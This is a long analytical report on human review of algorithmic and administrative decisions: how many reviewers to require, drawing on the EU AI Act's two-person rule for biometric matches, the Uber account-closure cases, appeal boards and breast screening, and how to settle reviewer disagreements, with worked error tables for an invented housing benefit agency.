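Some evidence suggests that more time could help. For *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (2021), Busey, Heise and colleagues recorded where 121 examiners looked during 1,444 difficult comparisons. Examiners who missed a match that their colleagues generally saw tended to spend less time and look at fewer parts of the prints. But an examiner may stop early because nothing looks promising, so this does not prove that a longer search would have succeeded.

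The studies of repeated judgements suggest that a second person adds more than a second look by the same person, for both fingerprints and faces. However, the same person's second look came a week or seven months later, which is not the same as spending 20 more minutes on an open file. None of these studies randomly assigned cases to either two reviewers or one reviewer with twice the time, and none tested reviewers on benefit claims.

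Until someone does, an agency can choose based on why its officers miss errors. If the woman's loan letter is on page 40 and her officer stopped at page 25, the officer needs more time. If the officer read the letter but believed that loans count as earnings, another 20 minutes probably won't help, and neither will a colleague from the same training course. A second reader from the legal team or a debt advice service would have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

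## How many reviewers do existing rules demand, and why?

Most review mandates let the organisation decide how many reviewers to use. The EU's AI Act sets one explicit minimum. Under Article 14(5), at least two people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Tribunals have been choosing between one decision-maker and several for much longer. In a Dutch dispute over closed Uber accounts, judges had to decide whether agreement between two employees counted as human review.

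### The AI Act's two-person rule

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans. In the text published by the European Commission, the stadium may take no "action or decision" based on that match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Article 14 rarely requires full review, but here the stadium must have every match checked before it turns anyone away. The rule does not apply when the cameras miss a banned fan, because there is no match to confirm.

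The system's provider must either build the two-person check into the system or specify it as a measure for the stadium to carry out.

The Act's recitals explain its purpose but are not binding on their own. Recital 73 justifies the stronger oversight by the "significant consequences" an incorrect match can have for a person. The requirement is also meant to impose little burden. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

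None of this clearly prevents the second person from seeing the first person's answer. "Separately" implies two acts of verification, but two colleagues could each log a confirmation after only one of them had studied the images. A stadium that wanted independent reviews would have to hide the first answer from the second reviewer, which the Act does not expressly require.

The two-person requirement has a large exception. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from it, but only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. The recital justifies the requirement by the harm of false matches, but it gives only a thin explanation for the exception, the "specificities" of these fields.

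Remote biometric identification is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

### Are two people enough?

Laux criticised the rule in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, for giving no reason why biometrics needed two overseers instead of one. The recital in the final Act explains why biometric identification needs stronger oversight, but not why adding a second person is the right way to strengthen it.

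Laux also argues that if the rule is meant to make oversight more competent, it should add a third member, since two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining judgements. This is correct for a simple vote, because two people who disagree have no majority and two who agree give the answer either would have given alone. It is less true of graded judgements. In Carragher and Hancock's face-comparison experiment, averaging two people's ratings raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

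Under Article 14(5), both people must confirm rather than vote, so either of them can block action. In an invented example, a system reports 10,000 matches, 1,000 of them false. Each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for acting on a match | False matches acted on | True matches rejected | All mistakes |
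|---|---|---|---|
| One person confirms | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Two people both confirm | 10 | 878 | 888 |
| Two out of three confirm | 28 | 65 | 93 |

Two reviewers who must agree make the most mistakes overall but act on the fewest false matches, which are the mistakes the recital is concerned about. With these figures, the pair is better than one reviewer if acting on a false match does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a true one. It is better than a majority of three only if acting on a false match does about 45 times as much harm. Laux's preference for three is therefore reasonable for a stadium, where rejecting a true match lets in one banned fan. The case for unanimity is stronger where the next step is to detain someone.

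A second reviewer also helps less if both people find the same faces confusing. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would act on 55 false matches instead of 10.

It is also unclear whether "at least two" allows a third person to settle a disagreement, because the article neither provides for a third opinion nor plainly forbids one. If one checker confirms a match and the other does not, the stadium could ask a third person and act if that person confirms. Two people would then have verified the match separately, which seems to satisfy the text. This is the majority rule in the last row. It would be accurate and add little work, since the third person would have to look at only about one match in ten, but it would nearly triple the number of false matches acted on.

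### One member or a panel

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice, hears appeals against the decisions of immigration judges, including deportation orders. It traditionally decided cases in panels of three. In 1999, to deal with a growing backlog, the department began allowing single members to affirm some decisions, and in 2002 it made single-member decisions the norm. A single member could uphold a judge's decision without writing an opinion.

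The 2002 rules reserved panels of three for six kinds of case. A panel could settle inconsistencies between immigration judges, set a precedent, or take a case of major national importance. It could also review a decision that did not follow the law or a clearly mistaken finding of fact. Reversing a decision also generally needed a panel, unless a new law or precedent plainly required the reversal.

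Those criteria select cases where the Board's decision will affect many people or where something seems to have gone wrong. They do not include how much the individual stands to lose. One member could uphold an order deporting someone to a country where they feared persecution, but reversing it generally took three. The AI Act's rule, by contrast, requires more people before an organisation may act against someone.

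This way of allocating cases depends on the one member who reads the file first. If that member overlooks the judge's mistake, the case looks routine and never reaches a panel. The housing agency would face the same problem if one officer decided which refusals deserved a second reading.

After the change, the number of immigration cases that people took to the federal appeals courts rose several-fold within a few years, and some judges there harshly criticised the Board. In the 2005 case Benslimane v. Gonzales, the federal appeals court in Chicago noted that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits in the preceding year. This is weak evidence about panel size alone, because people choose which decisions to challenge, the Board was deciding cases faster, and the 2002 reform also cut its authorised size from 23 members to 11. But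 it does suggest that an agency that uses fewer reviewers per case can shift some of the work to the next level of appeal. The criteria described here are those of 2002, and the department has changed the Board's procedures several times since.

Britain's social security tribunal has matched its panels to the subject of the appeal. Under a practice statement from 2013, a judge sat with a doctor in disputes about whether someone was fit for work. Appeals about the main disability benefits had a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. In most other cases, including housing benefit, the judge sat alone.

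Here the number of reviewers depends on the kinds of knowledge a case requires. The doctor is there to understand the medical evidence, which a second judge would do less well. Under this approach, the woman whose loan repayments were mistaken for earnings would get one judge, because her case depends on a rule about income.

### The Uber account cases

Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so drivers from several countries have gone to court there to challenge the closing of their accounts. They argued that software had dismissed them, in breach of the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

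Uber drivers won an early case by default because Uber did not appear. Zwenne (2022) quotes the judgment of 24 February 2021, in which the Amsterdam District Court declared that decisions to close drivers' accounts were solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court gave Uber a week to reactivate the accounts. Uber told ITV, in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), that it had not known about the case, while the drivers' lawyer said that bailiffs had served the summons at its Amsterdam headquarters. Because Uber presented no defence, the judgment contains little about how its staff reviewed accounts.

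Uber did defend a separate case brought by four drivers it had accused of fraud. It said that software looked for signs of fraud and that a specialist risk team then investigated, following internal protocols. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and if they disagreed, a third would investigate, according to a 2021 news report reposted by DP Tribune.

On 11 March 2021 the district court ruled for Uber on this point, finding that there had been "meaningful human intervention" (reported by the law firm De Clercq in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). Two of the drivers still won access to the personal data behind the decisions, because Uber had not told them which fraudulent acts it alleged (summarised in WageIndicator's *March 2021*).

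The finding rested on a rule of procedure. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team. The court therefore did not have to test whether the two employees had examined anything. The paper nevertheless calls the case clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

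The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, holding that Uber had closed three of the four accounts through solely automated decisions. Uber again pointed to its two employees, who had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had not explained how those employees influenced the outcome, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

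According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the work of the risk team in Kraków was much more than a symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, emphasises that the ruling overturned the earlier finding on human review.

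The fourth driver lost because the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and no one disputed that.

The judges decided only that Uber had not proved its case about three drivers, not that two reviewers are too few or that every review needs an interview. A detailed record of what each employee had read, and of cases in which the team had rejected the software's fraud signal, might have changed the result. A description of the procedure was not enough, even though its safeguards looked strong on paper. Closing an account took two votes out of a possible three, the same majority rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the biometric example. But the calculation in that example assumes that each person examines the evidence. If the employees simply accept the fraud signal, two or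 three of them will produce the same result as the software alone.

The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision applies only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading as too narrow in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Under the court's reading, Uber would not have had to explain that logic to the three drivers if the court had accepted the two-person review as genuine. A company that adds token reviewers therefore wastes their time and may also deprive drivers of the information they need to contest a mistake.

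In a later dispute over Uber's compliance, the district court found in October 2023 that Uber had not given two of the drivers the required information. It owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied only more details about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records the October ruling.

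The fine that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber in 2026 mostly concerns other decisions. Among permanent account closures, it covers only those for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Uber says it never permanently closed an account for fraud without human review and disputes that it automated any permanent closures, according to a Reuters report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The fine therefore does not show whether the two-employee procedure worked.

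The appeal ruling should worry anyone who plans to rely on logged confirmations under the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation can follow the Act's rules on automation bias and still make what the GDPR counts as a solely automated decision. They add that outsiders can almost never prove that a person really made a decision. The same problem could arise under Article 14(5). A log with two entries one second apart would show that two people clicked, but a court could still ask what they had looked at.

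### Reasons for requiring more than one person

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to require more reviewers, but it justifies a higher number only under certain conditions. Laux notes that people with different experience and ways of solving problems can cancel out one another's biases, and that under favourable conditions a diverse group may outperform experts. Groups can also polarise or amplify their members' mistakes, so Laux rates the effect on competence as highly uncertain. The argument for diversity fits the British tribunal's mixed panels better than Uber's two employees, who worked in the same team under the same protocols.

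Laux is more confident that having several reviewers protects against bad motives, and suggests this as a possible purpose of Article 14(5). As with a jury, a briber would have to reach several people instead of one. If one officer in 100 would take a bribe and the agency pairs officers at random, both officers would be corrupt in about one pair in 10,000. The safeguard works only against actions that need both officers' approval. If the housing agency requires two officers to approve a payment, a dishonest officer can no longer approve a friend's payment alone, but a hostile one can still block an honest claim.

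Adding reviewers does less to counter pressure from above, because that pressure affects every reviewer at once. Two officers with the same daily target have the same reason to hurry. Members of the Board of Immigration Appeals work for the Attorney General, whether they sit alone or in threes. An extra reviewer helps more if that person reports to someone else, and the AI Act's recital allows this by letting the two checkers come from different organisations.

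Another reason to require several reviewers is legitimacy. A decision that binds others may need broader backing than one that settles a single file, which may explain why the Board used panels to set precedents. People may also find a refusal easier to accept if several reviewers considered it. But Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop, and warns that such trust is misplaced if the oversight doesn't work. One employee who called the three Uber drivers and listened might have helped them more than two who never did.

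Severe harm can justify a second reviewer for some cases when the other reasons are too weak to justify one for every case. Suppose that 5,000 of the housing agency's 100,000 refusals would probably lead to an eviction, and that the usual 4% of these are wrong. One officer would find 140 of the 200 wrong refusals. A second reading of all 5,000 files would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one officer's working year, and would find another 42 if the officers erred independently, or 21 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Avoiding each eviction would therefore take between 40 and 80 hours of work, which many agencies would accept. If either officer's objection were enough to stop a refusal, the second reading would also lead to about 140 more mistaken payments.

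## What should happen when reviewers disagree?

Suppose two officers separately read the file of the woman whose loan repayments the algorithm counted as earnings. One wants to pay her, and the other wants to uphold the refusal. This is a split case, one on which reviewers reach different conclusions, and the agency has to settle it before it can answer her.

If two officers read all 100,000 refusals and err independently, they will disagree on about 7,270 a year. Only 1,680 of those refusals (23%) are wrong. When both officers object, 96% of the refusals are wrong, and when neither objects, 0.4% are. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to review the file again, without assuming that the officer who objected is right.

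### Slips, unclear rules and differences of judgement

The two officers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking the relative's letter about the loan. Or both may have read the letter, but the rule is unclear because the agency's manual doesn't cover informal loans within a family. Or the manual may be clear that genuine loans don't count as earnings, but the letter is undated, and competent officers can differ on whether to believe it.

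The remedy depends on why the officers disagree. If one of them made a slip, pointing to the letter will usually settle the matter. If the rule is unclear, a third officer can settle the woman's claim, but the next claimant with a family loan may face the same disagreement and get the opposite answer. If the officers differ in judgement, more reading or a better manual may not lead them to agree, so someone must have the authority to decide.

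The agency can't always tell which kind of disagreement it has, partly because the same person can judge the same case differently at different times. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice, and their two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. Similarly, an officer who defends a refusal today might have overturned it last month. Asking both officers which documents and which rule they relied on, before anyone else takes over the file, should reveal many slips and unclear rules.

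Grgić-Hlača and colleagues add that variation between people can be valuable when it reflects different knowledge or moral views. But in fields such as insurance and credit rating, organisations expect similar cases to get similar answers. A benefits agency is closer to an insurer, because a claimant's payment shouldn't depend on which officer reviews the case.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers reach the same conclusion. If two officers each read the same 100 refusals, their percentage agreement is the number on which they reach the same conclusion.

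| | Second officer objects | Second officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First officer objects | 5 | 5 |
| First officer accepts | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 files, or 90%. But each officer accepts 90% of refusals, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. Both would object to 0.1 × 0.1 of the files and both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 of them, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance,

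κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is 1 if the officers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If they had each objected to half the files and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The same 90% agreement can therefore give a much lower kappa when objections are rare than when they are common.

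Neither measure shows whether the officers are right. The table compares two pairs of officers, each reviewing all 100,000 refusals. Every officer notices 70% of wrong refusals and objects to 3% of correct ones, but in the second pair the two officers' mistakes of each kind have a correlation of 0.5.

| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Split cases | 7,270 | 3,630 |
| Percentage agreement | 92.7% | 96.4% |
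| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Wrong refusals that both miss | 360 | 780 |
| Correct refusals to which both object | 86 | 1,480 |

A manager who saw only the first three rows would prefer the second pair, which is worse at finding errors. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a shared misunderstanding.

An agency that looks for unclear rules only in cases where reviewers disagree can miss some. Two Meta reviewers agreed that a news report about the Taliban broke the company's rules, and Meta removed it. According to the Oversight Board's decision, Meta later decided that the removal was a mistake because its rules allow people to report on banned organisations. The Board inferred from the reviewers' agreement that they did not understand the rules well.

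A procedure for settling disagreements cannot help with cases on which reviewers agree, and in breast screening these can include most of the cancers that screening does not find. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022), two Norwegian radiologists independently read each of 487,118 women's mammograms. In the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 911 cancers that it had not found, and in 735 of those cases (81%) neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. Many of these cancers were probably invisible at the time. In reviews the paper cites, radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on only 20% to 25% of the earlier images.

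Average agreement can also stay the same when individual judgements change, because the changes can cancel out. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares readers' labels with an AI system's under two labelling conditions. Average agreement was about 55% in both, but in about a fifth of the 5,188 reader-item pairs, the reader agreed with the AI in one condition and not the other. Readers also agreed with about 86% of the AI's positive findings and about 20% of its negative ones. The housing agency should therefore report agreement separately for refusals and approvals, and for each common ground for refusal.

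### Ways to settle a split, and the errors each one leaves

Discussion takes the fewest resources. The two officers compare their reasons, and whoever overlooked something can change their mind. Each should record a conclusion before they talk, as in any double reading. According to Legal Action Group's *Majority or unanimity*, tribunal members who disagree should make every effort to reach unanimity, for example by postponing the decision until the minority has read the majority's written reasons.

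If discussion fails, the agency can use arbitration, in which another reviewer settles the case. When the only choices are to pay or refuse, an arbitrator who reads the file independently produces the same result as a majority vote among three reviewers. The arbitrator can be a senior official, which suits disagreements caused by unclear rules because that person may have the authority to fix the rule as well as decide the case. Seniority is less obviously useful when the disagreement comes from a slip, which a careful junior colleague could find just as well.

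A casting vote lets one of the original reviewers settle the disagreement. In a two-person panel, this is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because if discussion never changes anyone's mind, the outcome is always what the reviewer with the casting vote would have decided alone.

A default rule sets in advance which outcome stands if reviewers disagree. It takes no extra time and can favour either side. The table shows how these methods would work on the 100,000 refusals, assuming that all officers are equally good, make mistakes independently and don't persuade one another.

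| Rule for splits | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong outcomes left | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either objection is enough | 3,640 | 5,674 | 6,034 | 0 |
| Both officers must object | 1,960 | 86 | 2,126 | 0 |
| The first officer has a casting vote | 2,800 | 2,880 | 4,080 | 0 |
| A third officer decides | 3,136 | 254 | 1,118 | 2,420 |

Arbitration by a third officer leaves the fewest wrong outcomes, but it may not be the best rule for every agency. Compared with arbitration, letting either reviewer's objection win corrects another 504 wrong refusals and adds 5,420 mistaken payments. That rule is better if a wrong refusal does at least 11 times as much harm as a mistaken payment, which could well be true when the refusal leads to eviction. The threshold is somewhat lower if the agency also counts the 2,420 hours of arbitration it would save.

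Arbitration corrects 1,176 more wrong refusals than requiring both officers to object, but it also adds 168 mistaken payments. On accuracy alone, requiring both to object is therefore better only if a wrong payment does more than seven times as much harm as a wrong refusal. It may also be better when refunds are small, because each extra correction through arbitration takes about two hours, which is hard to justify for a few dollars.

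The arithmetic assumes that the third officer, who arbitrates, is no better than the other two. The arbitrator might notice more errors, because almost a quarter of the refusals in the arbitration queue would be wrong instead of one in 25. But they could also make the same mistakes as the first two officers.

### The Social Security Appeals Council

In the US disability system, the Appeals Council reviews decisions by administrative law judges, and its rules make it easier to uphold a decision than to change one. Denying a request for review takes one signature and leaves the judge's decision in place, while granting review takes two (Social Security Administration, *Recommendation to Appeals Council*, 2015). If the first two members disagree about granting review, they must discuss the case and try to agree. If they can't, the case goes to a third member.

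According to Bush's *Appeals Council*, a chapter from a guide for lawyers, the A judge passes a case to the B judge only after concluding that the Council should review it. Officials assign A and B judges partly by the claimant's Social Security number and choose the C judge, who breaks ties, by rotation among the division chiefs. This makes it harder for anyone to pick a sympathetic C judge. Under the Social Security Administration's regulation, *Proceedings before the Appeals Council*, a claimant who appears in person to argue a case gets a panel of at least three, and the chair can send a case to a larger body of at least five.

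This sequence would save a great deal of work on the housing refusals. One officer would read all of them, a second would read only the 5,680 to which the first objected, and a third would settle the about 3,630 cases on which the first two disagreed.

| | Two officers read every file, a third settles splits | Appeals Council sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Readings after the first | 107,270 | 9,310 |
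| Wrong refusals overturned | 3,136 | 2,548 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 254 | 170 |

The sequence produces about four-fifths of the corrections with less than a tenth of the extra readings. Claimants whose first reader misses an error lose out, because no second reader sees their files. Bush reports that most claimants' lawyers think the Council has always upheld too many wrong decisions. Requiring only one signature for a denial could be expected to have that effect, but these lawyers represent only one side, and the Council's standards of review may matter as much as the number of signatures it requires.

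### Ties that favour the claimant

When a California health plan refuses to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary, the patient can ask outside clinicians for an independent medical review. Under *Section 1374.33* of the California Health and Safety Code (2022), the majority's recommendation prevails if more than one clinician reviews the case. If they are evenly split, the decision must be "in favor of providing the service". The result binds the plan. The text on FindLaw shows the same rule for ties in disputes in the state's workers' compensation system.

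With two reviewers, letting ties favour the claimant means that either reviewer's objection is enough to overturn a refusal. This rule looked hard to justify in the housing example, but it is much easier to defend in reviews that people request. About 1,360 claimants request a review each year in the example, 400 of whom were wrongly refused. If two officers read those files, the rule corrects about 50 more wrong refusals than arbitration would and adds about 54 mistaken payments. A wrong refusal then needs to do only slightly more harm than a wrong payment for the rule to be worthwhile, compared with 11 times as much when officers read every refusal. An agency could reasonably use this rule for appeals and a different one for routine checks.

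A standard of proof can have a similar effect. British war pension claimants once had the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Legal Action Group describes a 1946 Scottish case, *Brown v Minister of Pensions*, in which the court thought a tribunal chairman's firm dissent in the claimant's favour should itself have convinced the other members that reasonable doubt existed. Where claimants have to show that they are probably entitled, one reviewer's dissent doesn't settle the matter in the same way.

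### The limits of a casting vote

When members of a British tribunal disagree, the majority decides, and the presiding member has a casting vote if the votes are equal (*The First-tier Tribunal and Upper Tribunal (Composition of Tribunal) Order 2008*). The Court of Appeal's decision in *PF (Nigeria) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) restricts when the presiding member may use that vote.

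A judge and a non-legal member heard a Nigerian man's appeal against deportation after his convictions for drug offences. The judge believed the man was being rehabilitated and had a close relationship with his children. The other member doubted the man's rehabilitation and was not satisfied that his relationship with his partner was continuing. The judge concluded that his own view prevailed because of his "assessment and interpretation of the law", and allowed the appeal.

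The Court of Appeal held that this was an error. A presiding judge may generally use the casting vote to settle a disagreement about the law, but these two members disagreed about basic facts that could decide the whole case. A different panel had to rehear the appeal. Legal training is a reason to prefer a judge's reading of a rule, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling whether a witness is truthful. The same distinction makes sense outside courts. In the housing agency, a supervisor could decide whether family loans count as earnings, while an officer new to the case should decide whether the woman's letter is genuine.

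A new hearing is expensive, and the tribunal that first ordered one in this case expected such deep disagreements to be very rare. With 7,270 splits a year, the housing agency could not start again every time, but it could have two new officers read the case afresh only when the facts are disputed and someone might lose their home.

### Meta's Pakistani parliament case

In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that public officials, including himself, should be sacrificed or "hanged". Over three months, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times for possibly breaking its rules on incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then disagreed about the post. Meta's policy and subject specialists decided it broke no rule, and the Oversight Board upheld the decision to leave it up.

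Judging whether the speech was figurative required knowledge of Pakistani politics, which a third general reviewer might not have had. Experts whom the Board consulted said that politicians there often use such provocative language. It therefore made sense to refer the disagreement to specialists. But the post reached them because the news outlet's account was in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts additional review. The Board's summary does not give the disagreement as the reason. If the housing agency worked like this, a disagreement over a well-known charity's claim would go to a specialist, but the same disagreement over the woman's claim might not.

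The case also involved an exception for posts that raise awareness. Users could not see this exception at the time because it appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, but the company has since added it to its public rules.

### Consensus and arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have resolved disagreements between radiologists in several ways. In Norway, the two radiologists discuss any mammogram that either found at all suspicious, and they consult a third if they can't agree. In Germany, one suspicious reading leads to a conference between both readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch arrangement in which the readers discussed the case, and the woman had further tests if either reader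 still wanted them.

Two readers with a way to settle disagreements generally do better than one. Taylor and Potts found in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading* that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers than single reading (by roughly 2% to 15%) and called back fewer women (by roughly 4% to 8%). English figures in AuntMinnie's *does double reading improve breast cancer screening* fit this pattern. The first readers alone would have called back 4.76% of women and found cancer in 0.80%, while double reading with arbitration called back 4.08% and found cancer in 0.88%.

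Discussion between reviewers has produced similar gains. In *Screening mammography*, which covers 54,808 women, the first reader found cancer in 0.68%, the second in 0.63%, and the two by consensus in 0.78%. The false alarm rate under consensus was 2.35%, no higher than that of the more cautious reader.

These comparisons measure the benefit of a second reader together with the benefit of how disagreements are settled. *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) examined the disagreements separately. Among 65,779 women, two radiologists initially disagreed about 332. They settled 149 cases by discussion. The other 183 went to a panel of three, which sent a woman for tests if any member thought it necessary. The panel sent 89 women, and 20 of them had cancer. Of the 94 women it did not send, three had cancer two years later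 at the spot the first two radiologists had disagreed about.

Sending all 183 women for tests would have meant 94 more referrals and found at most three more cancers. That is at least 31 referrals per additional cancer, compared with between four and five for the women the panel chose. As with the housing refusals, whether three earlier diagnoses justify at least 91 unnecessary referrals depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis and an unnecessary referral each do. The results do not show whether discussion or arbitration is better, because the panel saw only the cases that discussion had failed to settle. This report has no strong direct comparison of the two in screening, so an agency could reasonably start with discussion because it costs less.

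Cases that split reviewers remain riskier even after the reviewers settle their disagreement. In the Norwegian programme, radiologists dismissed 30,242 mammograms after discussion, nine in ten of which had split the two readers. The women screened had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before their next screening, compared with women whose two readers had both seen nothing. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that in Switzerland, radiologists had discussed the screening mammograms for 26% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, although they normally discuss about 10% of cases.

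The housing agency should expect the same. After a third officer settles the cases on which the first two disagreed, 8.5% of the refusals still in force in those cases are wrong. That is about twice the rate among all refusals and 21 times the rate among refusals to which neither officer objected. An agency with a few hundred hours to spare could use them to review these files again later. It could also tell the claimants that the officers disagreed, since these claimants have more reason than most to appeal.

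Arbitrators may also differ from one another. In the Scottish data that de Vries and colleagues analysed, arbitrators called back between 0% and 100% of split cases, depending on which two radiologists had disagreed. Chance explains part of that range because some pairs had very few splits, so an agency should wait for a reasonable number of cases before it judges an arbitrator.

### When the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm

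A reviewer can also disagree with the algorithm, for example by objecting to an automated refusal. In a post on what it calls the myth of AI errors, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues against the common assumption that the human should then prevail. It says that rules requiring human review wrongly imply that the machine must be mistaken whenever a person disagrees with it.

The firm's main example is a doctor and a machine that each judge 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. If the doctor's judgement always prevails, a cancer that only the machine detected goes untreated. Removing a mole for testing is a minor procedure, so it is better to test whenever either one identifies cancer, even though this produces more mistakes in total. The firm would let the machine overrule the person in a few situations, such as when a delivery truck detects that its driver has fallen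 asleep. For credit card fraud, it would let the machine act at once and let a person reverse the decision afterwards.

It also proposes a safety net, based on a workflow for reading mammograms. The radiologist first reads certain images without knowing how the machine classified them. If the radiologist sees no sign of cancer but the machine classified the image as cancer with high confidence, a warning prompts the radiologist or a colleague to look again and make the final decision.

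Evidence from screening supports part of this argument. In the London test of software as a second reader, human pairs rejected 93 of the software's correct warnings. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German radiologists discussed every mammogram that either human reader had flagged, plus those that software rated as high risk. Adding the software's cases raised the number of discussions from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, but the programme also called back 149 more women. Always following the software would also have done harm, because it missed 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four of an aggressive type.

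The housing figures are also a reason not to let a reviewer overrule the algorithm automatically, because slightly more than half of a single officer's objections are mistaken. But always siding with the algorithm would leave all 4,000 wrong refusals in place. Getting a second officer's opinion on each objection, as in the Appeals Council sequence, removes most of the mistaken objections and keeps most of the justified ones.

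One reply, based on accountability, is that someone must answer for a decision. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) treats correcting errors as only one reason to involve humans in content moderation. A person can also give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected and take responsibility. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". A claimant cannot ask an algorithm why it discounted her letter, and an official who had to follow the algorithm could truthfully say that the refusal was not their decision.

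This is a strong objection to letting the algorithm prevail in benefit claims, but a weaker one to asking another person to review the case. UNESCO accepts that responsibility may rest with an organisation as well as an individual, and Vargas Penagos cites scholars who think that EU platform law already assigns liability without needing a human moderator to bear it. The argument doesn't require the first officer's view to be final, so an agency can let the algorithm's disagreement trigger a second review while leaving the decision to people. The European guidelines require the officer to have the authority to change the decision, which the officer would lack if the algorithm's output prevailed automatically.

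However, requiring a second opinion only for objections may lead officers to object less often, because agreeing with the algorithm ends the matter while disagreeing starts a procedure. The online workers similarly rejected fewer figures when rejection took more typing. The agency can limit this effect by making referral a single click and by not counting overruled objections against the officer. It could also skip the second opinion when the officer has found a document that the algorithm never received, because the officer and the algorithm have then not really judged the same case.

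The order in which people join the process also affects its cost. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) tests this on spinal images from clinical trials. Arbitration was needed in 49% of cases with two human readers, 60% when an AI model replaced the second reader, and 39% when a second person read only the cases on which the first person and the AI differed. This last arrangement became the cheapest once arbitration cost about three times as much as an ordinary reading. It still worked with a model that gave random scores, because the disagreements brought in a second human reader and the cost only returned to that of an all-human process. An agency with few senior officers could likewise send an objection to an ordinary colleague before a specialist.

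### What to record, and when to change the rule

The agency should keep a record of the conclusion each officer reached before any discussion, and of the documents and rule that officer relied on. If the file contains only the final answer, nobody can later tell a unanimous decision from one that a supervisor imposed. The agency should also record why the officers disagreed, who settled the disagreement and why, and the result of any appeal.

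Legal systems differ on how much of a disagreement the person affected should see. When California's medical reviewers disagree, the patient and the health plan receive each reviewer's analysis without the reviewers' names. The state also publishes anonymised decisions in a searchable database. By contrast, under the practice statement that applied in the Nigerian deportation case, a tribunal's written decision should not reveal a dissent or even that the decision was by majority. Secrecy makes the tribunal look united, but a claimant who knows that one officer believed her can make a better appeal. The Californian approach seems preferable for an agency, but internal records should show the disagreement whichever approach it takes.

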